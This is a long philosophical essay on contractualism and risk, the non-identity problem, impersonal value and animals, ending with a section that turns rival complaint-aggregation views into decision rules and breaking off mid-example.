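Scanlon originally rejected the ex ante view because of rules that are in everyone's interest beforehand but later do terrible things to a few people. His example was a rule under which doctors choose a few people at random and force them to undergo painful and dangerous medical experiments. Suppose the experiments would kill one person in 100,000, and the resulting treatments would save one in 1,000. Before the doctors choose, each person has an expected complaint of 0.001 against the rule and 0.1 against doing without it.

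Frick's answer is the decomposition test, which Suikkanen (2019) explains in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*. If a policy takes several voluntary actions, those carrying it out must be able to justify each action to everyone at the time they perform it. Drawing the names may pass this test. But when the doctors are about to operate on the woman whose name they drew, she has a complaint of 100 and nobody else has more than 0.1 at stake, so the policy fails at that stage.

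The risky vaccine passes the test, because once the children have received it, nobody has to do anything further to the unlucky ones. Policy R fails if the officials draw a name and then kill that person, but it may pass if the death follows from a random process that they start once. The test therefore matters whenever people set a policy before they know whom it will harm, as they do with a vehicle's policy.

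In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer (2021) applies the test to a story told by Anatol Rapoport, who could not vouch for its truth. At an Allied air base in the Second World War, only a quarter of the pilots survived their allotted missions. Under an alternative plan, half of the pilots, chosen by lottery, would have flown with extra bombs and too little fuel to return, and the other half would not have flown. This would have cut each pilot's risk of death from 75% to 50%, but the base rejected the plan. The decomposition test supports that decision, because after the lottery the commanders would have had to send particular pilots to certain death.

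Steuwer then changes the story so that every pilot takes off and neither the pilots nor the commanders know which planes carry the bombs. As far as anyone can tell, each pilot still has a 50% chance of survival when the order comes. The plan now seems to pass the decomposition test, although just as many men will die.

### Knowing that somebody will die

Reibetanz pressed this problem in 1998 with an example about an unexploded mine. A hundred labourers will till a field, and one of them is certain to hit the mine. Only you can find and remove it, but going out in the bad weather will give you pneumonia. The explosion would be ten times as bad for its victim as pneumonia would be for you. On the ex ante view, each labourer has only a 1% chance of injury, so his expected complaint is a tenth as strong as yours and you may leave the mine there. Reibetanz thought the victim's complaint should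 count in full, because it doesn't matter morally that we don't know who he is.

Rüger makes a similar point about the vaccines. Suppose doctors have tested every child and know that the selective vaccine will fail exactly 1,000 of them, but a computer fault has erased their names. Each child now has a 0.1% chance of death as far as anyone knows, so the ex ante view permits the vaccine. If somebody restores the records, the view forbids the vaccine, although nothing about it or the children has changed. Frick does accept that doctors may use such a vaccine when it would cost too much to find out whom it will fail.

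In one of Rüger's examples, a villain holds 26 hostages, each in a glass box. One box is ordinary glass and the others are heavier glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, which will kill the person inside, or at the other 25, which will leave each of those people slightly but permanently disfigured. If you refuse to choose, he will kill everyone. Disfigurement is a harm of 5.

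If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, her complaint of 100 outweighs any complaint of 5, and you should save her on both views. Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where. If the villain shoots at the ordinary box, each hostage has an expected complaint of 100/26, or about 3.8. If he shoots at the others, each has an expected complaint of 25 × 5/26, or about 4.8. On the ex ante view, you should therefore let him kill whoever is in the ordinary box.

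With only 19 people in the heavier boxes, the same calculation would favour saving that person, since 19 × 5 is less than 100. Rüger objects that the choice depends on the number of hostages even though that number makes nobody's injury better or worse, and this looks like the adding up that contractualists set out to avoid. Frick can reply, correctly, that the number changes each hostage's own prospects, which he calls counting the numbers without aggregating, and any of the hostages would choose the same way for her own sake. But the person who dies is in that box from the start, and dies to spare others a much smaller harm.

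In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (2013), Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve argued against relying on what limited information suggests is best for everyone. As Steuwer presents their reasoning, we give little weight to consent that a person would give only because she lacked information. In the case of the lost records, a single guardian for all the children could not tell which of them the selective vaccine would fail. But she would know that full information would reveal a conflict between 1,000 children who need the partial vaccine to survive and 999,000 who would keep the use of both legs without it. She would have no reason to treat the choice as free of conflict just because she could not see who was on which side.

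### Victims whose fate is already fixed

The argument from full information assumes that there is something to know. Steuwer tests this assumption with a sequence of cases from Otsuka's *Risking Life and Limb* (2015). A comet carrying a deadly pathogen is approaching the United States. One way of stopping it will cause Bob Johnson, who lives in Florida, to lose a leg. The alternatives endanger forty million Californians instead. Otsuka devised the first three cases in the table, and Steuwer added Gas.

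| Case | What happens in California | Chance that anyone dies | Expected strongest complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | A dust cloud kills the one resident with a certain genetic predisposition | 100% | 100 |
| Wheel | A random wheel releases a ball that kills exactly one resident | 100% | 100 |
| Guns | Each resident independently has a 1 in 40 million chance of being shot dead | 63% | 63 |
| Gas | There is a 1 in 40 million chance that a gas kills everybody | 0.0000025% | 0.0000025 |

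In all four cases, each Californian has a 1 in 40 million chance of dying, as far as anyone knows, and the expected number of deaths is one. On the usual ex ante view, Bob should therefore keep his leg in every case. Otsuka thinks Bob should lose his leg in Dust and Wheel, because somebody in California is certain to die otherwise.

Gas is awkward for the ex post view. An ex post contractualist who cares about each death equally should treat all four cases alike. In Guns she can do this by counting every possible victim, because the chances that at least one person dies (63%), at least two die (26%), at least three die (8%), and so on add up to one expected death. But in Gas she would have to add up forty million tiny complaints to match Bob's, and Steuwer sees no good way to allow this without also letting the football viewers add up theirs. If she doesn't add them, an expected death counts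 in full in Wheel but for almost nothing in Gas.

The ex post contractualist might say that a small risk of death is different in kind from a small disappointment. Steuwer answers that the ex ante contractualist could then make the same claim and add up the Californians' risks in the Wheel case, which would remove much of the reason for preferring the ex post view.

Steuwer proposes keeping the ex ante formula but using objective chances, which depend on how the world is and not on what anyone knows. In Dust, the Californian with the genetic predisposition is already a particular person, and the dust is certain to kill her. She has a complaint of 100 even though nobody knows who she is. In Wheel, nobody has more than a 1 in 40 million chance of death until the wheel spins, so Bob keeps his leg. This view also forbids the order to the pilots in both versions of the story, since the men in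 the loaded planes are doomed when they take off.

He defends the difference by asking whom a president could address when justifying the choice. She could address the Californian with the genetic predisposition, whoever that is. Before the wheel spins, there is no particular person whom it will kill, and if the president protects the Californians by sacrificing Bob's leg, there never will be. She therefore could not tell Bob for whose sake he lost it.

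The ex post view can also give different answers depending on whether the same people decide together or in smaller groups. Suppose everyone in the town of 1,000 must either suffer a harm of 1 or run an independent 1/1,000 risk of death. In a group of ten, the chance that anyone dies is just under 1%, so the expected strongest complaint is slightly less than 1 and the ex post formula permits the risk. In a group of eleven, the expected strongest complaint is about 1.1, and the formula forbids the risk. A hundred neighbourhoods of ten could therefore each permissibly take the risk, but a town council could not take it for all of them, although each person's risk would be the same. Steuwer makes this argument with Californian counties and a chemical that would clean their water, and finds it absurd that merging groups in which nobody has a complaint could give someone a complaint.

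Steuwer's view also faces the objection that if the laws of physics already settle everything, all victims may seem doomed and none merely unlucky. He replies that chances depend on the level at which we describe the world. Even if the exact force on a coin determines how it will land, a person can only choose to toss it, and at that level of description the outcome is open. Whether a drive ends in an accident is open in the same way, so driving is permissible on his view.

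It also makes the biology of a vaccine morally important. Two vaccines might kill the same number of children, none of whom a doctor could identify beforehand. If the first kills through random mutations, the deaths are bad luck, but if the second kills through a genetic predisposition, particular children are bound to die if they receive it. Steuwer accepts that we may therefore use the first vaccine but not the second. He compares the victims to people who lose a lottery, who have less to complain about if they really could have won. This is a reason to care about the difference, but the children lose exactly as much either way, and having had a chance probably doesn't make up for much of that loss.

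### Identified and statistical victims

Many people think it is more important to rescue someone they can identify than to prevent deaths among people they cannot identify. Frick tests this with a miner, Gareth, who will die in a collapsed shaft unless his employers spend all their available money on rescuing him. They could instead spend it on making the mine safer, which would reduce the risk of a fatal accident for each of 100 other miners from 3% to 1% and save an expected two lives.

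On the ex ante view, Gareth has a complaint of 100 against not being rescued, and each of the others has a complaint of 2 against going without the safety work, so the employers should rescue Gareth. Frick agrees, and thinks the ex post view gets the case wrong, because on that view the two miners who would die have complaints as strong as Gareth's and outnumber him.

Rüger replies that two deaths are only the expected number. The chance that the safety work would save at least two people is about 60%, and an ex post contractualist can take that into account. The formula given earlier, however, favours Gareth. If we treat the avoidable risk as an independent 2% for each miner, the chance that at least one of them dies for lack of the safety work is about 87%. The expected strongest complaint is therefore 87, against Gareth's 100.

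Larger numbers are a problem for both formulas. With a million other miners, the safety work would save about 20,000 lives. Each miner's expected complaint is still 2, so the ex ante view still favours Gareth. The ex post figure approaches 100 but can never exceed it, so the ex post contractualist also needs some way to let numbers count. Frick concedes that his view goes too far even with a thousand miners and twenty expected deaths, and proposes that contractualists should also consider people's well-being in general. Rüger points out that defenders of the ex post view could make the same move whenever their view gives an unwelcome result. He suspects that a theory with this much freedom would no longer explain much.

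Steuwer considers a version of the problem in which the wheel releases ten balls. Each Californian's risk is still only 1 in 4 million, so the contractualist verdict is that Bob keeps his leg, though ten people will die. Steuwer compares this verdict to a right that we may override only to prevent a catastrophe, and thinks we should depart from it if enough people would die. He also softens his view with partial aggregation, which can let two people who would each lose a 50% chance of survival outweigh one who would otherwise be certain to survive. But this doesn't help the Californians, whose individual risks are far too small to compare with losing a leg.

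### Treating the risk as a burden of its own

Suikkanen tries to combine the two views. If somebody plays Russian roulette with a gun pointed at Smith and the gun does not fire, Smith can still complain that he was in danger. If it fires, he can complain about both the danger and the injury. Suikkanen calls this view risk-acknowledging ex post contractualism. It counts both the harm a person actually suffers and the risks she had to live under as part of her complaint. The individualist restriction allows these to be added together because both belong to one person.

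On this view, a child called Ben, whose leg is paralysed under the partial vaccine, can complain about the paralysis and about having faced it as a certainty. Stephen, who dies under the risky vaccine, can complain about his death and about having faced a 0.1% risk of it. Suikkanen argues that Ben's combined complaint may be stronger. If it is, the view supports Frick's conclusion that we should use the risky vaccine.

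The numbers make this difficult to accept. Suppose the complaint about risk is k times the expected harm. Ben's total is then 20 + 20k and Stephen's is 100 + 0.1k, so Ben's is stronger only if k is greater than about 4. Facing the certainty of a paralysed leg would have to be more than four times as bad as the paralysis itself, and it is hard to see what the extra burden could be.

Suikkanen leaves open how strong complaints about risk are, and says that some version of his view will fit whatever the right verdicts turn out to be. This protects the view from counterexamples, but if we choose the strengths of complaints to fit the verdicts, those strengths cannot also explain the verdicts.

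Suikkanen's treatment of the miners relies less on such weights. Gareth can complain about his death and also that he could not rely on other people's assurances of help. The second complaint could break the tie when there are two other miners. When there are a million, Suikkanen thinks each miner who died would have a stronger complaint than Gareth's, because of the danger of living under a rule that always put rescue before prevention. But that depends on how often such choices arise, since a single one adds only two percentage points to anyone's risk.

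### Fried's dilemma

Fried thinks neither view can give contractualists a workable alternative to adding up harms and benefits. On the ex post view, people know how a principle will turn out for them, so anyone who will die under it can reject it. Few of us would agree to die so that others could avoid chicken pox or have a new bridge that eases traffic. The ex post view would therefore forbid virtually every activity that carries a risk of serious harm.

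If people know only their prospects, each will want the principle with the best expected results for herself. When everyone faces the same prospects, each person's expected complaint is the expected total of all complaints divided by the number of people. In the town of 1,000, the total is 100 under policy R and 1,000 under S, so each person's expected complaint is 0.1 under R and 1 under S. The option that minimises each person's expected complaint also minimises the expected total, so the ex ante view becomes cost-benefit analysis.

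In Norcross's example of Agnes and the billion headaches, the ex ante view protects Agnes as long as we know that she is the one with the fever. But if a billion and one people know only that one of them has it, each would accept a one-in-a-billion risk of death to avoid a day of headaches, so the ex ante view would let the patient die.

Fried accepts that the two methods give different results when some people know they are in more danger than others, but she thinks such cases are exceptional for bodily harm. The exceptions still matter to the contractualist. The risky vaccine and the selective one each kill about 1,000 children and leave the rest unharmed, so adding up harms gives no reason to prefer the risky one, but the ex ante view sharply distinguishes them.

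Ex post contractualists can try to show that their view forbids less than Fried supposes. In *The Luckless and the Doomed*, Holm (2018) argues that ex post contractualism is still viable. One reply, which Suikkanen finds in both Holm and James, is that activities such as aviation also save lives, so forbidding them would leave somebody with an equally serious complaint. This reply works well for air ambulances but is less convincing for holiday flights.

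### Paying people who bear the risk

Much of the debate, which Rüger surveys in *Contractualism and Risk* (2025), is about whether people may impose a risk at all. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (2025), Endörfer asks what people who impose a risk owe to those it harms. His example is Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm when debris falls from an aeroplane. Ten million people live under flight paths without benefiting from the flights, and each has a one in a million chance of such an injury, so we should expect about ten victims.

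Suppose $500,000 would fully compensate Jeb for his injury. An airline could pay that amount to each victim, or pay fifty cents to everyone at risk and nothing more to those it injures. Under either scheme, each person's expected payment is fifty cents and the airline's expected cost is $5 million. If we measure people's prospects by the money they can expect, the ex ante view gives nobody a reason to reject either scheme, and it would favour paying everyone one dollar over fully compensating the victims. Endörfer finds it callous to tell Jeb, after he has lost his arm, that the fifty cents was all he was owed.

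Defenders of the ex ante view can answer that people have good reason to prefer insurance to a small advance payment, either because they are averse to risk or because money is worth more to someone who needs an artificial arm. Endörfer replies to the point about risk aversion that people would again prefer the advance payment if it were larger, perhaps $10,000, and Jeb would still have far less than he needs. Defenders can also appeal to a general duty to help people in trouble. If that duty only requires taking Jeb to hospital, he is still treated callously. If it requires helping him as much as full compensation would, ex post contractualists can rely on it too, and then they also have no reason to forbid flying.

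Compensation therefore makes the ex post view much less restrictive. If $500,000 leaves Jeb no worse off, he no longer has a serious complaint against air travel, and the travellers' interest in flying can prevail. Yunmeng Cai defends a similar condition within the ex ante view, that nobody may impose a risk without a guarantee that compensation will reasonably reduce the victims' harm. She argues that the guarantee would also relieve the fear of those at risk, but Endörfer doubts that people fear a one in a million chance enough for this to be decisive.

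The scheme works only for injuries that money can compensate. If the debris kills Jeb, paying his family may answer their complaint, but it cannot reduce his. Endörfer maintains that the ex post view is less prohibitive than its critics think even where compensation is not feasible. In those cases, however, something other than compensation must justify flying over Jeb's farm.

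## Impersonal value: animals, nature and people not yet born

Jeb can object to the flights over his farm because falling debris might injure him. Some acts seem wrong even though nobody can object in this way. Examples are filling the Grand Canyon with rubbish, tormenting a stray dog, and adopting a policy that gives future people poor lives when they would never have existed without it. Contractualists have trouble with such acts because Scanlon's impersonalist restriction allows only people's complaints to count against a principle.

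### Why Scanlon excludes impersonal reasons

In *Contractualism and Justification*, Scanlon gives the example of filling the Grand Canyon with trash. He says people have personal reasons to oppose this, because they want to see the canyon unspoilt. He thinks there are also impersonal reasons, which come from the qualities of the canyon itself and go beyond anybody's wish to see it. In his theory, only the personal reasons can be grounds for rejecting a principle.

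Scanlon defends this with what he calls the remorse test: the feeling that is appropriate after doing wrong indicates what kind of wrong it was and what made it wrong. He recalls his reaction to Peter Singer's 1972 argument for giving to famine relief. It affected him that starving people had reasons to want his help and he was not responding to those reasons, not just that their starvation was bad. Someone who spoils the canyon should also feel remorse, but of a different kind. A passer-by who protests for the canyon's sake is pointing out reasons that have nothing to do with her.

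A critic could say that complaints are redundant even in the famine case. Starvation is bad for the person who starves, which seems enough to explain why we should prevent it. Scanlon replies that this badness counts but does not explain the particular wrong of treating someone in a way they have sufficient reason to reject. This reply will persuade people who recognise two kinds of remorse in themselves, but gives others little reason to change their minds.

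Scanlon now thinks he drew too much from the test. It suggests that a complaint must be personal, but leaves open whether something other than another person's complaint can make it unreasonable to insist on one's own. This lets him take the number of people into account when a rescuer must choose between groups. Impersonal value might matter in the same way. Nobody could reject a principle for the canyon's sake, but the canyon's value might make it unreasonable for somebody to reject a principle that protects it. Martin (2024), in *Navigating Nonidentity*, observes that Scanlon seems much more reluctant to loosen the restriction to personal complaints than the restriction on adding complaints up.

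### A landscape nobody will visit

Even with the restriction, impersonal value can affect complaints indirectly. Scanlon allowed in 1998 that people have personal reasons to want to live in ways that respond to what is valuable. Suppose a botanist spends her spare time and money protecting a rare orchid. She can object to a principle requiring her to give all of that time and money to strangers, because it would take away a worthwhile pursuit. Her complaint is about her own life, but it would be weaker if the orchid were not worth protecting.

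This works less well for a remote canyon that nobody will ever visit. Suppose a company wants to fill it with waste, which would save each customer a small sum. On the scale where death scores 100, each customer has a complaint of 0.1 against a principle that forbids the dumping, but a conservationist who has spent years defending the canyon might have a complaint of 5 against a principle that permits it. Her complaint is stronger, so the company must leave the canyon alone.

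If the conservationist dies, or if nobody ever took an interest in the canyon, the only complaints left are the customers', and the company may go ahead even though the canyon is no less magnificent. Her complaint may also be weaker than 5, because letting others dump waste does not force her to take part. A principle that required her to help would burden her much more.

Scanlon could answer that principles concern general positions, so the argument does not depend on one campaigner. Anyone who cares about wild places has reason to want assurance that they will survive, including places she will never see. This is a better argument, but it still misidentifies why destroying the canyon is wrong. Such people want the canyon to survive because of what it is like, and they would not regard their own disappointment as the main thing wrong with destroying it. Scanlon does not need to argue indirectly,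 through the people who care about the canyon, because he accepts that destroying great works of nature for trivial reasons is a moral wrong of another kind.

### A policy that is worse for nobody

The restriction causes more trouble when the effects fall on people. Parfit imagines a community choosing between two energy policies. One, which he calls the selfish policy, would be somewhat better for the people who choose it but would greatly lower the quality of life more than a century later. The table gives invented scores for quality of life, where any score above zero means a life worth living.

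| | Selfish policy | Cautious policy |
|---|---|---|
| Each present person | 81 | 80 |
| Future people who exist only under the selfish policy | 40 | Never exist |
| Future people who exist only under the cautious policy | Never exist | 80 |

Different people are born under each policy because the policies change where people live, whom they meet and when they have children. Martin notes that, after a few generations, nobody alive under one large-scale policy would have existed under the other.

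A present person would lose 1 under the cautious policy, so her complaint against it has strength 1. If a complaint requires being worse off than under an alternative, the people who score 40 under the selfish policy have no complaint against it, because they would not exist under the cautious one. The strongest complaints are therefore 1 against the cautious policy and 0 against the selfish one. The one-to-one comparison favours the selfish policy, and would do so even if the future score fell from 40 to 5.

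Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and it can arise with a single child. Katz, in *Contractualism, person-affecting wrongness and the non-identity problem*, discusses Wilma, whose condition makes her more likely to conceive a blind child. She could reduce the risk to the average by taking a cheap pill every day for two months before conceiving. She finds this inconvenient, conceives at once and has a blind daughter, Pebbles. If she had waited, she would have had a sighted son, Rocks. Pebbles has real hardships but is happy to be alive, and waiting would not have given her sight.

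Parfit thought that we cannot defensibly appeal to what merely possible people could reject, so on his view Rocks, who never exists, cannot object instead. Finneron-Burns (2016), in *Contractualism and the Non-Identity Problem*, agrees that we owe justification to future people but not to merely possible ones.

### Parfit's revision

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, many moral philosophers responded to the problem by giving up the idea that an act can be wrong only if it is bad for somebody. Parfit wanted contractualists to do the same by dropping the impersonalist restriction.

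Parfit accepted that Scanlon could define a sense of "wrong" that excludes impersonal reasons. But Parfit thought the theory should also tell us which acts are blameworthy, or give their agents reason for remorse, and the badness of outcomes is relevant to that however Scanlon defines "wrong". Scanlon could keep excluding impersonal reasons and admit that acts which fail his test may be justified if they prevent things from going much worse. Parfit thought it better to let people reject principles because of how bad the outcomes would be, so that the theory could help to explain everything that makes acts wrong.

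In *On What Matters*, Parfit based these impartial reasons on the well-being or moral claims of individuals, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism explains. We have reason to care how people's lives go, whoever those people turn out to be. The people who would have scored 80 cannot object to the selfish policy, but anyone alive now could reject a principle that permits it, because the policy would make things go much worse.

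Parfit expected this change to make little difference elsewhere. If a principle imposes a great burden on one person, she can object to the burden itself. He thought she might reasonably reject the principle even if small benefits to a great many others made the outcome better overall.

But in the energy case, each present person would give up 1 under the cautious policy, so the impartial reasons must outweigh a personal complaint. If they can outweigh a complaint of 1, we need to know whether they can also outweigh one of 30 or 100. Suppose ten million future people would each score 40 instead of 80. If the badness of the outcome is the sum of these differences, it comes to 400 million, which would outweigh anyone's complaint. In his remark about great burdens, Parfit assumes that there is a limit, but he does not say where it lies.

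The encyclopedia entry also discusses whether the revised theory would converge with rule consequentialism, on which the right principles are those whose general acceptance would make things go best. Everyone has the same impartial reasons, so where no one has a personal complaint, everyone would favour the principle with the best results.

### Complaints that belong to a position

Scanlon suggests instead that the objections that count are those anyone would have in a certain position, so we should ask what people in that position, if there were any, could object to. Here, they would be living under very bad conditions that result from policies the principle allows, but would not have existed without those policies. Scanlon does not find it obvious that such people lack an objection, but he admits that he has no worked-out view.

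Kumar develops the idea further by arguing, as Martin explains, that we can work out what an employer owes an employee without knowing who either of them is. An employer who violates these obligations wrongs the particular employee who works for her. In the same way, a selfish policy could wrong whoever ends up living with its effects. *Risking Future Generations* (Kumar, 2018) compares risky policies with a reckless driver who endangers you and your child but hits neither of you. Kumar thinks the driver has wronged you both. If he is right, one person can wrong another without leaving her worse off.

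The driver, however, exposed you to a risk of being worse off than you would otherwise have been. The people who score 40 never faced such a risk. Martin illustrates the difference with a choice between two treatment programmes for a painful disease. Treatment A works better but costs more. Treatment B helps less, and none of the patients who can have it can have A. "The future patient" in general does better under A, so she seems to have a complaint against B. But a particular woman who can have only B would get no treatment under A, and it would be perverse to reject B on her behalf.

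Martin concludes that we must describe a position narrowly enough to match the reasons of the people in it. She accepts the broad description when nobody knows which treatment a patient can have, because as far as anyone knows that patient could end up in either programme. But Parfit's two futures have different inhabitants, so each person could exist in only one of them.

Katz also thinks that appealing to types of people achieves only half of what its defenders want. It lets a contractualist say that Wilma broke a principle against careless conception, whichever child resulted. But to show that Wilma wronged Pebbles, we have to consider Pebbles's own reasons. Pebbles can complain about her blindness, but she also values her life, and Katz thinks it would be reasonable for her to find Wilma's conduct justifiable. If so, Wilma may have acted wrongly, but Pebbles has no special standing to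 resent it.

Scanlon's description of the position is narrower than Kumar's, because it includes the fact that these people would not otherwise have existed. They can therefore complain only that their conditions are bad in themselves, not that they might have had a better life. Martin lists Suikkanen and R. Jay Wallace among those who defend such complaints. Finneron-Burns similarly holds that we could not justify creating people whose lives are barely worth living by pointing out that we caused them to exist.

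A non-comparative account of harm helps with the worst futures. Suppose a person has a complaint whenever her quality of life is below 50. People who score 40 under the selfish policy can then object to it. But if the selfish policy would produce people who score 55 and the cautious one would produce people who score 95, nobody has a complaint, although the gap between the policies is still 40 points. The German article *Moralischer Kontraktualismus und das Nichtidentitätsproblem* likewise concludes that non-comparative harm gives contractualists at most a partial answer.

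Human extinction would leave no later people to complain. Finneron-Burns argued in a separate 2017 article that contractualists can object to the suffering, early deaths and distress that extinction would cause, but not to the absence of later lives or the loss of civilisation. A government that ignored an asteroid due next year would therefore wrong everyone alive. But if everyone freely decided not to have children, perhaps nobody would be wronged. Many people would still think that something of enormous value was lost, and a contractualist who agreed would have to explain that loss without appealing to a wrong done to anyone.

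### Wrong without wronging anyone

If the future people turn out to have no objection to the selfish policy, Scanlon would say that it is wrong simply because it leads to a much worse situation. He would then class it with neglecting one's talents or failing to care for one's children, which he also counts as moral faults outside what we owe to each other.

Katz points out that this answer leaves it unclear who may blame Wilma. If she has only failed to bring about the better outcome, Pebbles seems to have no more right to blame her than a stranger does. Courts face a similar difficulty when children with serious genetic disorders sue negligent doctors, because the children would not have existed without the negligence.

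The answer also divides cases that seem alike. Suppose an engineer cuts corners on a waste store, and a leak two centuries later makes a thousand people ill. If those people would have existed anyway, she has wronged them. If her work also changed who was alive by then, she has wronged nobody and only made the future worse. She could not know which was true. Scanlon raised a similar objection about rescue cases, finding it odd to say that saving only part of a group is wrong in one way, while saving the smaller of two separate groups is wrong in another.

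### Speaking for animals

Animals do not raise the non-identity problem in the same way, because an animal in pain already exists and we can say exactly what is bad for it. But an animal cannot consider a justification or reject a principle. Scanlon thinks that ignoring its pain is a moral fault, and he could place this fault, like the destruction of the canyon, outside what we owe to each other. He also suggested, however, that we might justify principles to a trustee who represents the animal.

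A trustee can speak for one animal at a time, so the trustee's objection can be treated as an individual complaint. Suppose an experiment would cause a monkey severe pain, scored at 30, and spare each of a million people a headache, scored at 0.1. If complaints are compared strictly one to one, the monkey's trustee could reject a principle permitting the experiment. If the experiment would instead save one person's life, that person's complaint, scored at 100, would outweigh the monkey's. Both results assume that the monkey's pain counts as much as the same pain in a human, and appointing a trustee does not settle whether it does.

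The monkey's trustee could object to pain, fear and confinement. She could not raise some of the objections that people can, since a monkey cannot take comfort in a promise or resent a principle that ranks it below others. It is also unclear how strongly she could object to a painless death if the monkey has no plans for its future. A trustee for the canyon would have no grounds to object to anything, because nothing can go well or badly for a canyon.

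The non-identity problem also arises for farm animals. A hen on an egg farm would not have existed if nobody farmed hens. If her life is worth living, her trustee cannot say that she would have been better off without the farm. The trustee can still object to cruelty that the farmer could stop without changing which hens exist. If the hen's life is not worth living, the trustee can object to breeding her at all.

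Utilitarians think this explanation is needlessly complicated. According to the objection in the encyclopedia entry, torturing an animal is wrong because of what the animal feels, not because its trustee could reject a principle. Utilitarians add that if suffering explains why it is wrong to harm animals, it should also explain why it is wrong to harm human beings.

A related objection is that Scanlon's use of trustees is ad hoc. He says people are special because they have reasons of their own, including reasons to object to certain treatment. This does not explain why we should appoint somebody to object for a creature that cannot. Anyone who gives a trustee to a pig but not to a river has decided, before comparing any complaints, that suffering is what matters. The test takes the list of affected parties as an input, so it cannot justify that list.

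A contractualist can reply that babies cannot assess justifications either, yet speaking on their behalf does not seem like a trick. But most babies grow up and can later ask why people treated them as they did, whereas a pig never will. The contractualist can instead accept the charge and do without trustees. As the entry suggests, our obligations to people may differ from any we have to animals because we cannot meaningfully justify ourselves to animals. This fits the remorse test better, but it means that someone who tortures a dog does not wrong the dog in Scanlon's sense.

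### When impersonal value conflicts with a complaint

Suppose a rockfall has trapped a caver, and rescuers can reach him in time only by blasting through a unique rock formation that nobody else will ever see. Almost everyone would save him. A contractualist who excludes impersonal reasons can explain this easily, because the caver has a complaint of 100 and nobody has a complaint against the rescue. A contractualist who admits impersonal reasons has to say why the formation's value does not outweigh his complaint, and whether the answer would change if the blast would wipe out a species. She might allow impersonal value to outweigh only minor complaints, such as the complaints of 1 against the cautious energy policy. She would then need a threshold, and the earlier disputes about which headaches and broken legs are relevant suggest that it would be hard to defend.

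In the energy case, excluding impersonal reasons has the awkward result that the strict test permits the selfish policy and forbids the government to impose the cautious one. Each present person loses 1 under the cautious policy, and nobody has a complaint against the selfish one, so each present person could reasonably reject a principle that allows the government to impose the cautious one. On this test, a tax to protect the distant future would therefore wrong the people who pay it.

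Scanlon can reply that the tax may still be right. When different parts of morality conflict, he says, we have to ask what we have most reason to do in a more general sense. We then weigh the impersonal reasons that he excludes from the test, and they may outweigh the taxpayer's complaint. But if these reasons count only after the test, the government has still wronged her for the sake of a better future and may owe her an apology or some compensation, whereas if they count within it, she has no justified complaint.

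## Writing the tests as decision rules

Whatever a designer decides about impersonal value, a program that compares people's complaints needs an exact rule for turning them into a choice. Let w_i(a) be how well person i fares under option a. Her complaint against a is the gap between a and the best she could have had:

c_i(a) = max over b of w_i(b) − w_i(a).

With complaints measured this way, the rival views about numbers become four rules:

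1. Minimax complaint: choose the option with the smallest value of max over i of c_i(a).
2. Lexical complaint: list the complaints against each option from strongest to weakest and choose the option whose strongest complaint is weaker. If the strongest complaints are equal, compare the next-strongest, and so on down the lists.
3. Relevance-limited sum: leave out every complaint weaker than r times the strongest complaint it competes with, add up the rest, and choose the option with the smallest total.
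4. Full sum: choose the option with the smallest value of Σ c_i(a).

Rüger describes minimax complaint as the most common way of specifying what contractualism requires. The relevance-limited sum is Voorhoeve's view, which Mann states as maximising the total strength of the relevant claims one satisfies. With two options, this is equivalent to minimising the total strength of relevant complaints, because anyone whose claim the rescuer satisfies would have had an equally strong complaint against the alternative.

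Suppose one person faces death and a machine can help either that person or everyone in another group. The verdicts below are original calculations, not results from the literature. They use the earlier harm scale (death 100, paralysis 60, broken leg 30, headache 0.1) and r = 0.5. Each entry shows whom the machine should help.

| The other group | Minimax complaint | Lexical complaint | Relevance-limited sum | Full sum |
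|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five facing death | Tie | The five | The five (500 to 100) | The five (500 to 100) |
| Two facing paralysis | The one | The one | The two (120 to 100) | The two (120 to 100) |
| Five facing a broken leg | The one | The one | The one (100 to 0) | The five (150 to 100) |
| A million facing a headache | The one | The one | The one (100 to 0) | The million (100,000 to 100) |

The first two rules use only the order of the harms, but the relevance-limited rule's verdicts also depend on r. If r were 0.3, the broken legs would count and the machine would prevent them. If r were 0.7, the paralyses would not count and the machine would save the one. The headaches would count only if r were 0.001 or less, so that verdict is much less sensitive to the choice of r.

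The lexical rule is the obvious way to program Kamm and Scanlon's tie-breaking argument, but it relies on exact ties, which are rare among real estimates. If the machine scores the lone person's death at 100 and each of the other five deaths at 99.9, perhaps because those people are slightly older, it saves the one. A programmer could treat complaints within 5 points of each other as equal, but this can produce cyclic rankings. Suppose the complaints against three options are (100, 0), (96, 10) and (92, 20). The first option beats the second and the second beats the third, because their strongest complaints count as equal and the next-strongest decide. But the third beats the first, because 92 is more than 5 points below 100.

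### Matching complaints step by step

The relevance-limited sum decides in advance which complaints count, which is what produces Tomlin's reversals. Van Gils (2019), in *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism*, sets out sequential claims-matching as a procedure for choosing between two groups without doing this. In slightly condensed form, it works as follows:

1. Find the strongest complaints left on either side. If both sides have complaints of that strength, pair them off and set the pairs aside.
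2. If one side still has some, look for complaints on the other side that are relevant to them. If there are none, or if together they do not outweigh the strongest complaints, help the side that has the strongest complaints.
3. Otherwise, set the strongest complaints aside together with just enough of the relevant ones to balance them.
4. Go back to step 1 with whatever remains. When only one side has complaints left, help that side. If neither has any, the procedure favours neither.

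In the row with one death and two paralyses, the death is the strongest complaint and has no equal on the other side. Paralysis is relevant to it, and the two paralyses outweigh it by 120 to 100. Balancing the death takes 100/60, or one and two-thirds, paralysis complaints. This leaves a third of a paralysis complaint, with a strength of 20, and no complaint on the other side, so the machine prevents the paralyses.

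That leftover third causes a problem if the dying person's side has other members, such as three people facing broken fingers, scored at 10 each. A broken finger is too minor to count against a whole paralysis complaint of 60, but it is relevant to a remainder of 20. If the program compares the fingers with the whole complaint, it prevents the paralyses. If it compares them with the remainder, the fingers outweigh it by 30 to 20 and the program saves the dying person. Van Gils thinks the program should compare them with the remainder. He admits that something as minor as a sore throat could then settle the choice when the remainder is very small, and he takes this as a reason to accept that sore throats may break ties.

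The procedure also does not specify which complaints to match. In one of his examples, each complaint is exactly as strong as two complaints one level below, and a complaint is relevant to complaints up to two levels above it.

| Level (1 is the strongest) | Complaints in group A | Complaints in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
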